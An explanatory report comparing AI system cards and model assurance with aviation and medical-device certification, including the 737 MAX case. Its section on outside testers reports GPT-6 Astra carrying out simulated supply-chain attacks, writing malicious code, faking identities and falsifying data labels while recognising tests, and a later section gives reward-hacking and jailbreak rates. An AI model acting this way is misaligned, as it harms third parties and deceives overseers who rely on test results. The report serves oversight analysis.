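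The FDA's final guidance on these plans recommends that the maker describe the planned modifications, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Suppose the maker of the tumor-detection software wants to retrain it once a year on images from new scanners. The description would identify the types of scanner. The protocol might require the new version to find at least 95% of the tumors in 500 scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, without raising more false alarms. In the impact assessment, the maker would consider whether the new version might do worse on older scanners and how the tests would reveal that.

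If the retrained version found only 470 of the 500 tumors, or 94%, the maker would have to stay with the old one. If the maker changed the protocol after seeing the result, or wanted the software to detect a different cancer, it would generally need a new submission. To limit gradual drift, Congress also requires a competitor that uses the device as a predicate to compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the maker later changed under the plan.

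The guidance favors a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify. An AI vendor could write such a plan for an update to one classifier. Writing one for a new general-purpose model would be much harder, because retraining alters many abilities at once. OpenAI's November update to ordinary ChatGPT conversations is an example. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場* (2026) reports that the new model's score on OpenAI's image-understanding test rose from 47.4% to 71.7%, and its rate of following complex instructions from 62.5% to 78.1%. According to GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, the model also refused legitimate requests slightly more often in a test of difficult prompts, and did slightly worse than GPT-6 Sol on extremist material that combined text and images.

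### Which version a system card describes

A model's name may not identify a single version. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, while users of ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, stayed on the July version. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, distinguishes the two by month of release. A ministry whose contract said only "GPT-5.6 Sol" could have received either.

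The November releases were also easy to confuse. On November 17, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Six days later it released the ChatGPT model, which it called "GPT-6.2". Mynavi News describes this model as a version of Sol adapted for everyday conversation and notes that the models in Codex and ChatGPT Work did not change.

GeekWeek reports that this third model reached the High level for AI self-improvement, although OpenAI had determined that Sol did not. Readers cannot tell from the shared name whether the extra training raised the model's ability, OpenAI assessed it differently, or GeekWeek confused it with Astra.

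OpenAI does publish new documents for many of these changes. It released *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7 and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on October 26. The addendum covers a model with a different name, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's index page, *Deployment safety*, also lists an addendum for a GPT-6 Luna update dated October 29, about three weeks after the previous Luna update. Dated documents are much better than silent changes, but a ministry using Luna would have to know which update it had before it could choose the right document.

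A model may also change while keeping the same name. In its original GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI said that the scores for older models came from recent snapshots and might differ from those in earlier cards. If two cards give different scores for a model, a reader cannot tell from the scores alone whether the model changed, the test changed or the difference is due to chance.

### Safeguards and late changes

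Anthropic ran the agent tests in its Opus 5.5 card without its production safeguards. A customer who receives the model with those safeguards should see failures less often than in the tests, if the safeguards work. The results are more relevant to a ministry that replaces the safeguards with its own filters, although it would still have to test those filters.

Anthropic also launched Opus 5.5 with a temporarily wider safety margin. When it narrows that margin, customers will have a different product even if the weights stay the same. A buyer who tested Opus 5.5 at launch would need to know when the margin changed and what it covered.

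OpenAI changed the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol for high-risk requests after seeing regressions in jailbreak resistance, according to passages of the system card quoted by thezvi. Thezvi credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly and thinks the change partly fixed the problem.

A buyer needs to know whether OpenAI measured each score in the card before or after the adjustment. Moving a refusal boundary can stop more attacks, but it can also block legitimate work. For example, a stricter model might treat a request from a clerk at the spare-parts depot for an ejection seat's explosive cartridge as dangerous. A device maker answering the FDA's questions could not classify such a change as purely a security fix, because it would affect what the product does for ordinary users.

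### Corrections to the card

Developers do amend their system cards. In the change log for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic corrected a statement about training on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that tests reasoning. It had written that it trained only on the public training puzzles, but it had trained on a reshuffled mix that included the public test puzzles. The scores it reported came from a separate set that it had not trained on.

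A small edit can change the reported conditions of a test. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the token limit in one section of the Opus 4.8 card from one million tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) to "an unlimited token budget". An unlimited budget could let a model work on a problem for far longer, so a customer who pays by the token might not be able to reproduce the result at an acceptable cost. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic added the word "frontier" to its description of a commitment about future models, to match the narrower wording of the original commitment.

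These entries record changes to a document, but Anthropic's change log for Claude Fable 5 also records a change to the product. Anthropic had changed a safeguard on requests related to developing frontier language models so that blocked requests would go to an Opus model. It updated the description and removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard. The entry lists four edits to the text and no repeated tests. With a change impact analysis, engineers would have identified the results that depended on the old safeguard and either repeated those tests or explained why they did not need to.

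A system card's wording can also change within hours. Thezvi noticed that on launch day OpenAI softened a passage about AI self-improvement in the GPT-6.2 card, from predicting a development to saying it might happen. A ministry that cites a system card in its own safety case should therefore keep a dated copy.

### The Pentagon's request for fewer refusals

In September 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) made public contract documents that The Intercept had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. They concern an agreement, worth up to $200 million over two years, for OpenAI to develop prototypes for the US military. A heavily redacted version of the contract, numbered P00003, includes a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6,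 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

OpenAI denies accepting the clause. Its spokesperson told Biddle that the released document appeared to be an early draft, that OpenAI rejected the wording and that the Pentagon removed it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

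OpenAI's account and the released text agree that the Pentagon proposed the wording. The documents do not show whether the final contract contained it or whether OpenAI built or delivered such a model. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI* notes that they also do not specify which kinds of request the model should stop refusing. It adds that the latest public version of the contract prohibits mass surveillance of Americans and use of the models to control autonomous weapons.

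Some coverage went further than the documents. *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported the Pentagon's statement that the phrase was in no active contract, but also quoted an outside expert who inferred a system with "little or no safeguards". A low refusal rate does not prove that, because the military could still restrict who uses the model, limit its tools and monitor its actions. The article's summary also described the papers as leaked, although the government released them in the lawsuit.

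### How a vendor can reduce refusals

OpenAI sells less restrictive models to approved cybersecurity specialists and reduces refusals in two ways. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that Daybreak Blue access removes the outer safeguards that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model itself stays the same and still refuses some requests, such as attempts to break into live systems as a security test. For Daybreak Red customers, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less.

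eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that in OpenAI's own test of advanced cyber requests, Sol with Daybreak Blue access completed 2%, the older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. OpenAI chose the requests, so the results are weak evidence about other subjects. But they show that two models with closely related names and a common origin can behave in nearly opposite ways.

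If a ministry asked for a model with fewer refusals, the vendor might remove filters, change the system prompt, retrain the model or do all three. The public system card would be least reliable after retraining, because the weights would be different. Even if the vendor only removed a filter, the card's results with that filter on would no longer apply.

A ministry's request for a model that refuses less can be reasonable. A bomb-disposal unit needs answers about explosives that a public chatbot should probably withhold. But training a model to comply more readily might also make it more likely to follow a malicious instruction hidden in a document. The ministry would need tests of the version it receives, covering both the requests it wants answered and those it still wants refused.

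### A configuration index for the depot

The following index is an invented example for the ministry discussed earlier, which wants a model to order spare parts. A real index would need more detail. The last column is a simple change impact analysis.

| Item | Example entry | What to test again if it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Release 3.1 and the hash of the weights file | All depot tests, and the vendor's safety tests for the new weights |
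| Serving software and hardware | Version 2.8, reduced numerical precision, processor type | A sample of orders, then everything if the answers differ |
| System prompt | Depot prompt 14 and its hash | All depot tests |
| Classifiers | Weapons filter 5.0, with its blocking threshold | Attacks that the filter should stop, and ordinary orders that it should allow |
| Refusal settings | Approved logistics account | Forbidden requests, and legitimate requests for hazardous parts |
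| Fallback model | Release 2.9 and its hash | All depot tests on the fallback model |
| Tools and permissions | May read stock and draft orders; may not approve them | Attempts to exceed permissions, and planted instructions |
| Data sources | Parts catalog of November 2 | Part numbers, prices and discontinued items |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2, medium reasoning effort | Accuracy, and how much answers vary between attempts |
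| Monitoring | Monitor 1.9, with alerts to the security office | Known cases of misbehavior, to check that the monitor flags them |
| Host network | Closed logistics network without internet access | Connections, failed connections and isolation from other systems |

A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, much like an aircraft program's data integrity check. Changing even one weight will almost certainly change the hash. The hash does not reveal the weights, so a vendor could give it to the ministry without exposing trade secrets. Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but the ministry still needs test results to judge whether the model is safe.

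The refusal boundary needs its own row because the vendor may adjust it for each account. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* explains that the boundary can be stricter for users the company considers high-risk. The fallback model also needs a row. If a filter redirects blocked requests to another model, as in Fable 5, the depot is using two models and has to test both.

Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, and reasoning effort controls how much work it does before answering. Mynavi News reports that the new ChatGPT model scored 64.5% at the highest effort on OpenAI's version of BrowseComp, a test of web searching, up from 54.4% for its predecessor. The depot could not tell from a result at the highest effort how the model performs at medium effort.

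Each setting the ministry leaves open multiplies the number of configurations to test. If it allowed four effort levels, two system prompts and two refusal settings, there would be 16 configurations. By the rule of three, testers need about 3,000 prompts without a failure to support a failure rate below 0.1%, so testing each configuration separately would take about 48,000 prompts. The ministry would do better to fix most of the settings.

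The depot's staff would still want to edit the system prompt. Aviation allows similar changes to user-modifiable software, the parts of a program that an airline may change within agreed limits without going back to the authority. The FAA expects the supplier to develop the modifiable part to at least its assigned software level, and engineers protect the rest of the program from it. A language model has no such separation because it processes the system prompt together with every request. An edit meant to shorten the model's answers could also change how it treats a spending limit, so the table requires all depot tests after any edit.

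The host network matters for the same reason the test bench matters in aviation. FDA staff say software validation includes checks in the product's actual or simulated place of use. OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use for outside customers, but the ministry could not assume the same monitoring would work on a closed network. Someone would have to install it there and decide who reads the alerts.

If the ministry runs the model on its own computers, it can calculate the hashes itself. If the vendor runs it, the ministry sees only the answers and has to trust the vendor's index or send an inspector. The ministry could also send the same 200 ordinary orders every day and count the refusals. If the refusal rate rose from 2% to 5%, the daily count would rise from about four to about ten, and staff would notice within a few days. They would not notice a new fault that affects one order in 10,000,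 because it would appear on average once every 50 days.

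## Who checks the evidence

A company can misjudge its own work, so someone who did not produce the evidence should check it. That person can stand in one of three relations to the company:

- A colleague works for the company but did not do the work under review.
- A delegate takes pay from the company but acts for the authority and answers to it.
- An official works for the authority, which can refuse approval.

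Aviation and medical-device regulators rely on checks by the manufacturer's own staff, outside testers, and delegates or officials. AI developers also have colleagues check their evidence and invite outside testers, but in the United States no delegate or official has to accept a model before its release.

### Colleagues inside the company

DO-178C defines "independence" narrowly. Where an objective requires it, someone other than the author must do the check, or a tool must do an equivalent one. At levels A and B, for example, the programmer who wrote the horn's line of code cannot check it against LLR-87. Only five objectives require independence at level C, and only two at level D. All of these concern quality assurance, whose staff must also have the authority to get faults corrected.

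Medical device makers' internal auditors also may not audit their own work. That rule comes from ISO 13485, an international standard that the FDA's quality regulation has incorporated since February 2026. The old regulation generally exempted internal audit reports from FDA inspection, and the new one dropped that exemption.

A colleague can catch a programmer's mistake, but usually has the same employer and deadline, and many of the same assumptions. DO-178C does not require the checker to report to a different manager. OpenAI goes further by requiring someone outside the training team to write a dissent.

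### Delegates who act for the authority

The FAA has far fewer engineers than the companies it oversees, and US law lets it delegate some of its work to private people. A Designated Engineering Representative is an engineer whom the FAA authorizes to find that particular data comply with the rules. Some work for the applicant, and others are consultants the applicant hires. A large manufacturer can also hold an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets it run a unit whose members make findings for the FAA.

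Delegates often know a system better than any government engineer could. They also depend on the company for pay and promotion, so the arrangement works only if the FAA supervises them and the company does not interfere with their work.

The FDA runs a smaller program of this kind. For some devices, a maker can pay an FDA-accredited organization to do the first review of a 510(k). That organization makes a recommendation, and the FDA aims to decide within 30 days of receiving it.

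### The FAA's software reviews

Engineers often describe the FAA's oversight of software as four reviews, which they call stages of involvement. The FAA set them out in the 2011 version of its software order:

| Review | When it takes place | What the reviewer wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | When most plans and standards are complete | Would following these plans satisfy every objective that applies? |
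| Development | When typically at least half of the requirements, design and code are ready | Is the team following its plans, and does the code trace to the requirements? |
| Verification | When typically at least half of the test and verification data are ready | Do the tests and reviews confirm that the team built what it specified? |
| Final | After the final build and all verification | Is the software ready for formal approval? |

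A reviewer who finds a flaw in the test plan at the first review can save the supplier from repeating months of tests. Even under that order, some projects combined reviews and others needed more than four.

The FAA's order no longer includes the four stages. In April 2017 the FAA deleted part of the review chapter "to allow flexibility in conducting software reviews". It then cancelled the old order on March 29, 2018, according to an FAA record, and replaced it with Order 8110.49A, which the GlobalSpec standards catalogue lists as active. Engineers still use the stage names, but a vendor who says the FAA requires four reviews is describing the older text.

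Under the current order, the FAA decides the scope and number of reviews, "if any", for each project. It considers the software level, the size and novelty of the product, and the experience of the applicant and the available delegates. Delegates may carry out both desk reviews and visits to the developer, so a program can pass without an FAA engineer visiting its developer.

The order includes sample worksheets for deciding how closely the FAA should look at a project. An applicant earns points for experience, proven ability, a good service record, a simple and familiar system, and capable delegates. More points mean less FAA involvement. The maximum is 212, and a level A project with more than 130 points gets medium instead of high involvement. A project that scored zero on every question about the system itself, including complexity and novelty, could still reach 170 if the company and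 its delegates had perfect marks. The scoring therefore gives an established company with an unfamiliar system less scrutiny than a newcomer. However, the worksheets are optional, and an FAA engineer can look more closely at a novel design whatever its score.

Reviewers work mainly by sampling. They may follow a few requirements down to the test results, or examine the coverage records for some parts of the program. Suppose the horn's supplier has 5,000 trace links and 2% of them are wrong. An engineer who checks 100 at random has about an 87% chance of finding at least one bad link:

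1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

If only five of the 5,000 links are wrong, the chance of finding one falls to about 10%. Sampling is good at exposing careless work but is likely to miss a rare mistake.

Before an official test, an FAA inspector also checks that the supplier took the correct software files from its controlled library, followed the approved steps for building and loading them, and put the right version into the right unit. Before a certification flight test, the inspector either watches the loading or examines the loading records.

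### FDA reviewers and inspectors

The FDA's own staff read most premarket submissions. The agency aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days of review time. If reviewers find gaps, they send the maker a list of deficiencies and pause the review period. The maker then has up to 180 days to answer. For the infusion pump, a reviewer might ask why the maker tested the dose limits for one list of drugs when hospitals can install their own lists. If the answers do not show that the pump is equivalent to its predicate, the FDA can refuse clearance.

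FDA investigators see evidence on site that the agency's reviewers do not. They normally inspect the factory before the FDA approves a Class III device through premarket approval, and may visit the hospitals that ran the trials. Most 510(k) devices reach the market without an inspection, though the FDA can inspect the manufacturer later. An investigator who sees apparent violations lists them on a form for the company's management, and the agency can follow up with a warning letter.

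FDA reviewers rarely test a device themselves. They judge whether the maker ran the right tests and whether the results support its claims, so they depend on the maker to keep honest records.

### How the 737 MAX passed certification

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor was giving false readings.

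The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted farther forward and higher. At steep nose-up angles, they made the control column feel lighter than the rules allowed. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing wanted pilots of earlier 737s to move to the MAX without simulator training, so it had a commercial reason to treat MCAS as a minor addition.

Boeing had an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), and the FAA relied on it more as the 737 MAX project went on. The Transportation Department's inspector general, in *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (2020), reported that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans. By November 2016, Boeing's ODA unit was responsible for 79 of 91. A panel of US and foreign aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded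 in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the plane's MCAS flight-control software to assess independently how Boeing proposed to certify it.

By then, Boeing had changed the design. MCAS originally worked only in unusual high-speed maneuvers. It activated when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the load from the maneuver were high, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after flight tests showed a similar handling problem at low speed, Boeing dropped the load condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could now activate soon after takeoff, based on a single angle-of-attack sensor, and move the tail about four times as far.

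Boeing tested the expanded MCAS in a simulator and still rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as a major failure condition, two classes below catastrophic. It did not send the FAA a revised safety assessment. The inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the expanded MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

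The rating depended on how quickly a crew would react. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the tail movement as a familiar malfunction and respond within about four seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in a 2019 safety recommendation that Boeing had simulated the tail movement without the sensor failure that would cause it. In the accidents, the false readings also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, which divided the crews' attention. MCAS could also start again five seconds after a pilot corrected it, and it did so more than twenty times on the Lion Air flight.

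The MCAS software met its requirements, which were to move the tail when the sensor reported a high angle of attack. An engineer could have traced every line of the program to a requirement, and an independent colleague could have checked the code against those requirements, and neither would have found anything wrong. The mistake was in the hazard rating on which the requirements were based. A rating of catastrophic would have ruled out the use of one sensor, because the rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

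Another fault did break a requirement. Boeing intended every MAX to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the display software gave the warning only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Boeing found this in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in a later update. It told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash, although a supplier that leaves a known fault uncorrected must disclose it.

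The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), cites a 2015 email in which a Boeing delegate asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. According to the committee, at least four delegates knew of that finding and none told the FAA. The committee also cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of responding delegates perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

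Delegation was only part of the problem. The committee also criticized FAA managers who sided with Boeing against their own technical staff on other safety questions. Some FAA employees had the facts about the expanded MCAS, but no single person or group at the agency was putting them together. Requiring officials to do every check themselves would not have solved that problem, and the FAA would have needed many more engineers.

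### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. (Boeing's prosecution was a separate matter.) Many of its provisions answer particular failures in the MAX project:

| Failure | Change in the law |
|---|---|
| FAA engineers did not know how far MCAS had grown | Airliner makers must give the FAA details of systems that act on the flight controls without a pilot's command, including how they can fail |
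| Nobody at the FAA tested Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions | The FAA must validate assumptions about human behavior before it delegates findings that depend on them |
| Boeing kept the old rating after a major change | The maker must assess the effect of each significant change on the whole aircraft, using realistic response times |
| Delegates felt pressure from their employer | The FAA approves members of the company's unit, and supervisors may not interfere with their work |

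Congress left delegation in place. An expert panel set up under the act reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganization of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them, because managers could still affect delegates' pay and furlough rankings. The FAA can also take back delegated work. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of them.

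### Outside testers in the GPT-6 Astra card

AI developers bring in outsiders by invitation. OpenAI describes six sets of outside tests in the Astra card:

| Tester | Subject | Version and access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Attacks outside an assigned task; ability to hide reasoning | The model's raw reasoning | Short testing time; no tests of whether agents evade monitors in practice |
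| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage in six scenarios | A near-final version for three days, with visible reasoning for two | The model often recognized the tests |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge, laboratory software tasks and refusals | Pre-release versions, one without refusal training, and two with safeguards | The card does not give the time allowed |
| Irregular | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Test systems without public internet access | The card does not identify the version |
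| Gray Swan | Prompt injection | A version with safeguards on | A fixed set of 1,810 known attacks |
| Four unnamed firms | Jailbreaks | A test connection that showed which safeguard had blocked a request | OpenAI set the criteria for a serious jailbreak |

AISI's tests produced evidence that OpenAI's own tests had not. OpenAI had planted a tempting target outside the assigned task in some very difficult hacking challenges, and Astra never attacked it. AISI built a simulation in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It wrote malicious code for a simulated open-source project and created fake identities to win the developers' trust. When AISI made the ban on internet use more explicit, Astra carried out such attacks in 2 of 500 runs.

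All of this happened in a simulation, as Astra often suspected. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are fake, the 12% figure is weak evidence of how it would behave on a real network. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. It also warned that other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted bounds.

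In a mock research project run by Apollo, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of Apollo's samples at one high effort setting and in 51% at the highest. Because of this test awareness and the short time available, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way. Few developers would include such a modest conclusion in a release document, and OpenAI deserves credit for doing so.

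The SecureBio tests show why a buyer should not rely on the developer's number alone. In OpenAI's evaluation, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biological requests. SecureBio found that the safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it thought the model should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. The requests and scoring differ, so both figures can be right, but a customer who had seen only OpenAI's figure might have expected a stricter model.

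### What outside testers cannot do

None of these testers could stop the release. OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient after a recommendation from the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. AISI is part of the British government but has no legal power to block a model. The other testers are private organizations, and OpenAI decides whether to invite them back.

OpenAI also controls what appears in its card. The safeguards section summarizes a longer internal report, and much of what readers learn about the outside tests comes from short summaries. Testers may publish separately, which makes it harder for a developer to leave out an awkward result, but what they can publish depends on the terms of their access and on what is safe to reveal.

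Short deadlines can prevent independent checks of the version that ships. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, about the model's April 2026 release, reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden requests, after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks. AISI could not run the tests it needed to verify the fix. In aviation, an FAA inspector would have had to confirm which version was in the test unit before the result counted toward approval.

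Outside AI testers have one advantage over certification officials in that they run the product and try to make it fail, while FDA reviewers and FAA software engineers spend most of their time on the applicant's records. AISI could discover a behavior that OpenAI had not looked for, but it could not go through OpenAI's problem reports to learn what staff had already seen, as an FAA engineer could at an aircraft supplier.

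METR has come closer to that kind of access. In August it used Anthropic's unpublished data to examine the company's claim about research speed, and it and Redwood Research later examined OpenAI's monitoring from the inside. Both developers agreed to the reviews, and METR could not require either company to make changes.

### Promises of embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

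An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training, see failed tests as well as published ones, and notice when staff change a threshold. Boeing's delegates had similar access and, at least formally, the FAA's authority, but some still kept quiet. An AI evaluator who found a serious problem would have no regulator to tell unless the terms of the job provided for one.

The value of the promise depends on who pays the evaluators, whether they may publish without the company's consent, whether the company can end the arrangement when it dislikes a finding, and who must respond to an objection. Anthropic has already withdrawn one voluntary commitment, its pledge to pause when safety measures fell behind, so a buyer has reason to want the terms in writing.

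### Audit bills and the White House accord

Financial auditing is a tested example of a system in which the company under examination pays the auditor. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which requires a committee of the company's board to hire the auditor, has a public body inspect audit firms, and bars the auditor from selling most consulting services to the same client. These rules do not prevent every bad audit, but they make it riskier for an audit firm to please its client.

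Proposals for AI contain parts of that system. California's SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. Developers could have used a certificate as a defense in lawsuits over injuries. That would have given them a reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, so the scheme would have depended heavily on how strictly the attorney general supervised the certifiers.

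AB 1405, another California bill, would require auditors to enroll with the state and would let the public report their misconduct. Enrollment would give the state a list of people to hold responsible, but it would not show that they are competent. Illinois has also taken up outside audits, in SB 315. SB 53, already law in California, requires large developers to disclose how involved outsiders were in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but a company can comply by reporting little involvement.

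On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor under it would be a contractor with a wider view than most, but not a regulator's delegate, because no authority would wait for the auditor's finding before allowing a release.

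Under any of these schemes, an auditor also needs a standard that the audited company did not write. An accountant, for example, checks a client's books against external accounting rules. An AI auditor who checks only whether Anthropic followed its own policy can report violations, but has no basis for reporting that the policy is too weak.

### Gray Swan's public tracker

Testers can avoid some of these problems by funding their own work. Gray Swan, which tested Astra for OpenAI, also runs the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 indicators, including resistance to prompt injection and safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Gray Swan says it funds the public assessments itself and keeps editorial control, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

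One indicator measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a test to get a high score without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this least often, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8% of the time, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 did it 50.9% of the time. Buyers can compare these figures because Gray Swan, unlike the developers, gave every company's models the same tests.

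The 0.8% figure also shows how limited the evidence can be. One failure in 25 single attempts would be 4%, so Gray Swan must have run scenarios repeatedly or scored them on a finer scale. A buyer learns less from repeated runs of 25 scenarios than from the same number of runs on separate tasks.

Gray Swan still has commercial relationships with companies it rates, including Nvidia, with which it developed 12 further safety tests. Even so, its published results showed Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL to be the most vulnerable model to prompt injection, with a 94.3% chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed. Gray Swan also works from outside the developer, so it can measure the product on sale but cannot inspect the developer's records or the versions that only staff use.

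### What the public can read

The public can read far more about a new AI model than about the software in an airliner. The FAA publishes a data sheet for each approved aircraft type, listing its limits and the rules it met, but the applicant keeps the test results and problem reports as trade secrets. The House committee learned about the emails and the 2012 simulator session because it had the power to investigate. Many MAX pilots did not learn that MCAS existed until after the Lion Air crash.

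The FDA publishes summaries of the devices it clears and approves. For a 510(k), the maker often writes the summary, and summaries can lack detail. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices*, a paper in npj Digital Medicine (2025), scored the summaries of 1,012 AI-enabled devices on 17 points, such as where the data came from and how well the model performed. The average score was 3.3. Nearly half the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no measure of performance. Scores had risen by less than one point since the FDA and its partners published principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021.

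FDA reviewers receive the full submission, so they may have seen good evidence even when the public summary is poor. But a hospital choosing between two tumor detectors often cannot tell from the public record which one was tested on patients like its own.

Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns 28 system cards from nine developers into a set of trading cards, so that readers can compare the safety evidence and look for gaps in the reporting. By its count, the Astra system card alone runs to about 28,000 words. Outsiders have used the detail in system cards to dispute Anthropic's reasoning on biological weapons and to spot a change of wording on launch day.

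Readers of a system card cannot check much beyond its text. A reader of the Astra card knows that AISI counted 60 attacks in 499 runs, but cannot open the transcripts to see how many began with Astra writing that the network looked fake. The FAA, by contrast, can demand an aircraft supplier's test records.

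## Legal accountability and duties to report failures

An aircraft or device maker that gives a US regulator false evidence can lose its approval and face prosecution. The maker must also report certain failures after sale, and people injured by the product can sue. AI developers had few specific duties of this kind in the United States until a California law took effect in January 2026.

### Signed statements in aviation

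An applicant for a type certificate must give the FAA a statement certifying that it has complied with the applicable requirements. Delegates also sign for their own findings. For example, a Designated Engineering Representative who accepts a horn supplier's test data signs a form that identifies the data and the rules they satisfy. After an accident, investigators can therefore find out who accepted which evidence.

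FAA regulations prohibit fraudulent, intentionally false or misleading statements in an application. The ban also covers records that an applicant keeps to show compliance, so a supplier breaks it by falsifying a test log, even one it keeps in-house. The FAA can refuse, suspend or revoke an approval for a violation. Under a separate criminal statute, anyone who knowingly lies to the federal government about a material fact, or conceals one, can go to prison for up to five years. Under the 2020 certification law, the FAA can also fine an airliner maker up to $1 million each time it knowingly fails to disclose required details of a safety-critical system.

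A company can make a mistaken judgment without making a false statement. Prosecutors charged Boeing over what its employees had told the officials who set pilot training, not over its rating of MCAS as a major failure condition, though that rating was badly wrong.

### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Prosecutors alleged that two Boeing technical pilots had misled the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group about MCAS. The group, which decided how much training pilots needed, did not know that MCAS could now operate at low speed.

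Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the Justice Department would drop the charge after three years if the company kept its promises. AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) breaks the total into a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion (about 70%) for airlines that had bought the MAX, and $500 million for the victims' heirs. Prosecutors charged only one individual, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

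The department had not consulted the victims' families about the agreement. Judge Reed O'Connor ruled in October 2022 that this violated their rights but later concluded that he had no power to give them a remedy. Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, complains in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the appeals court called their challenge premature in 2023 and too late in 2026.

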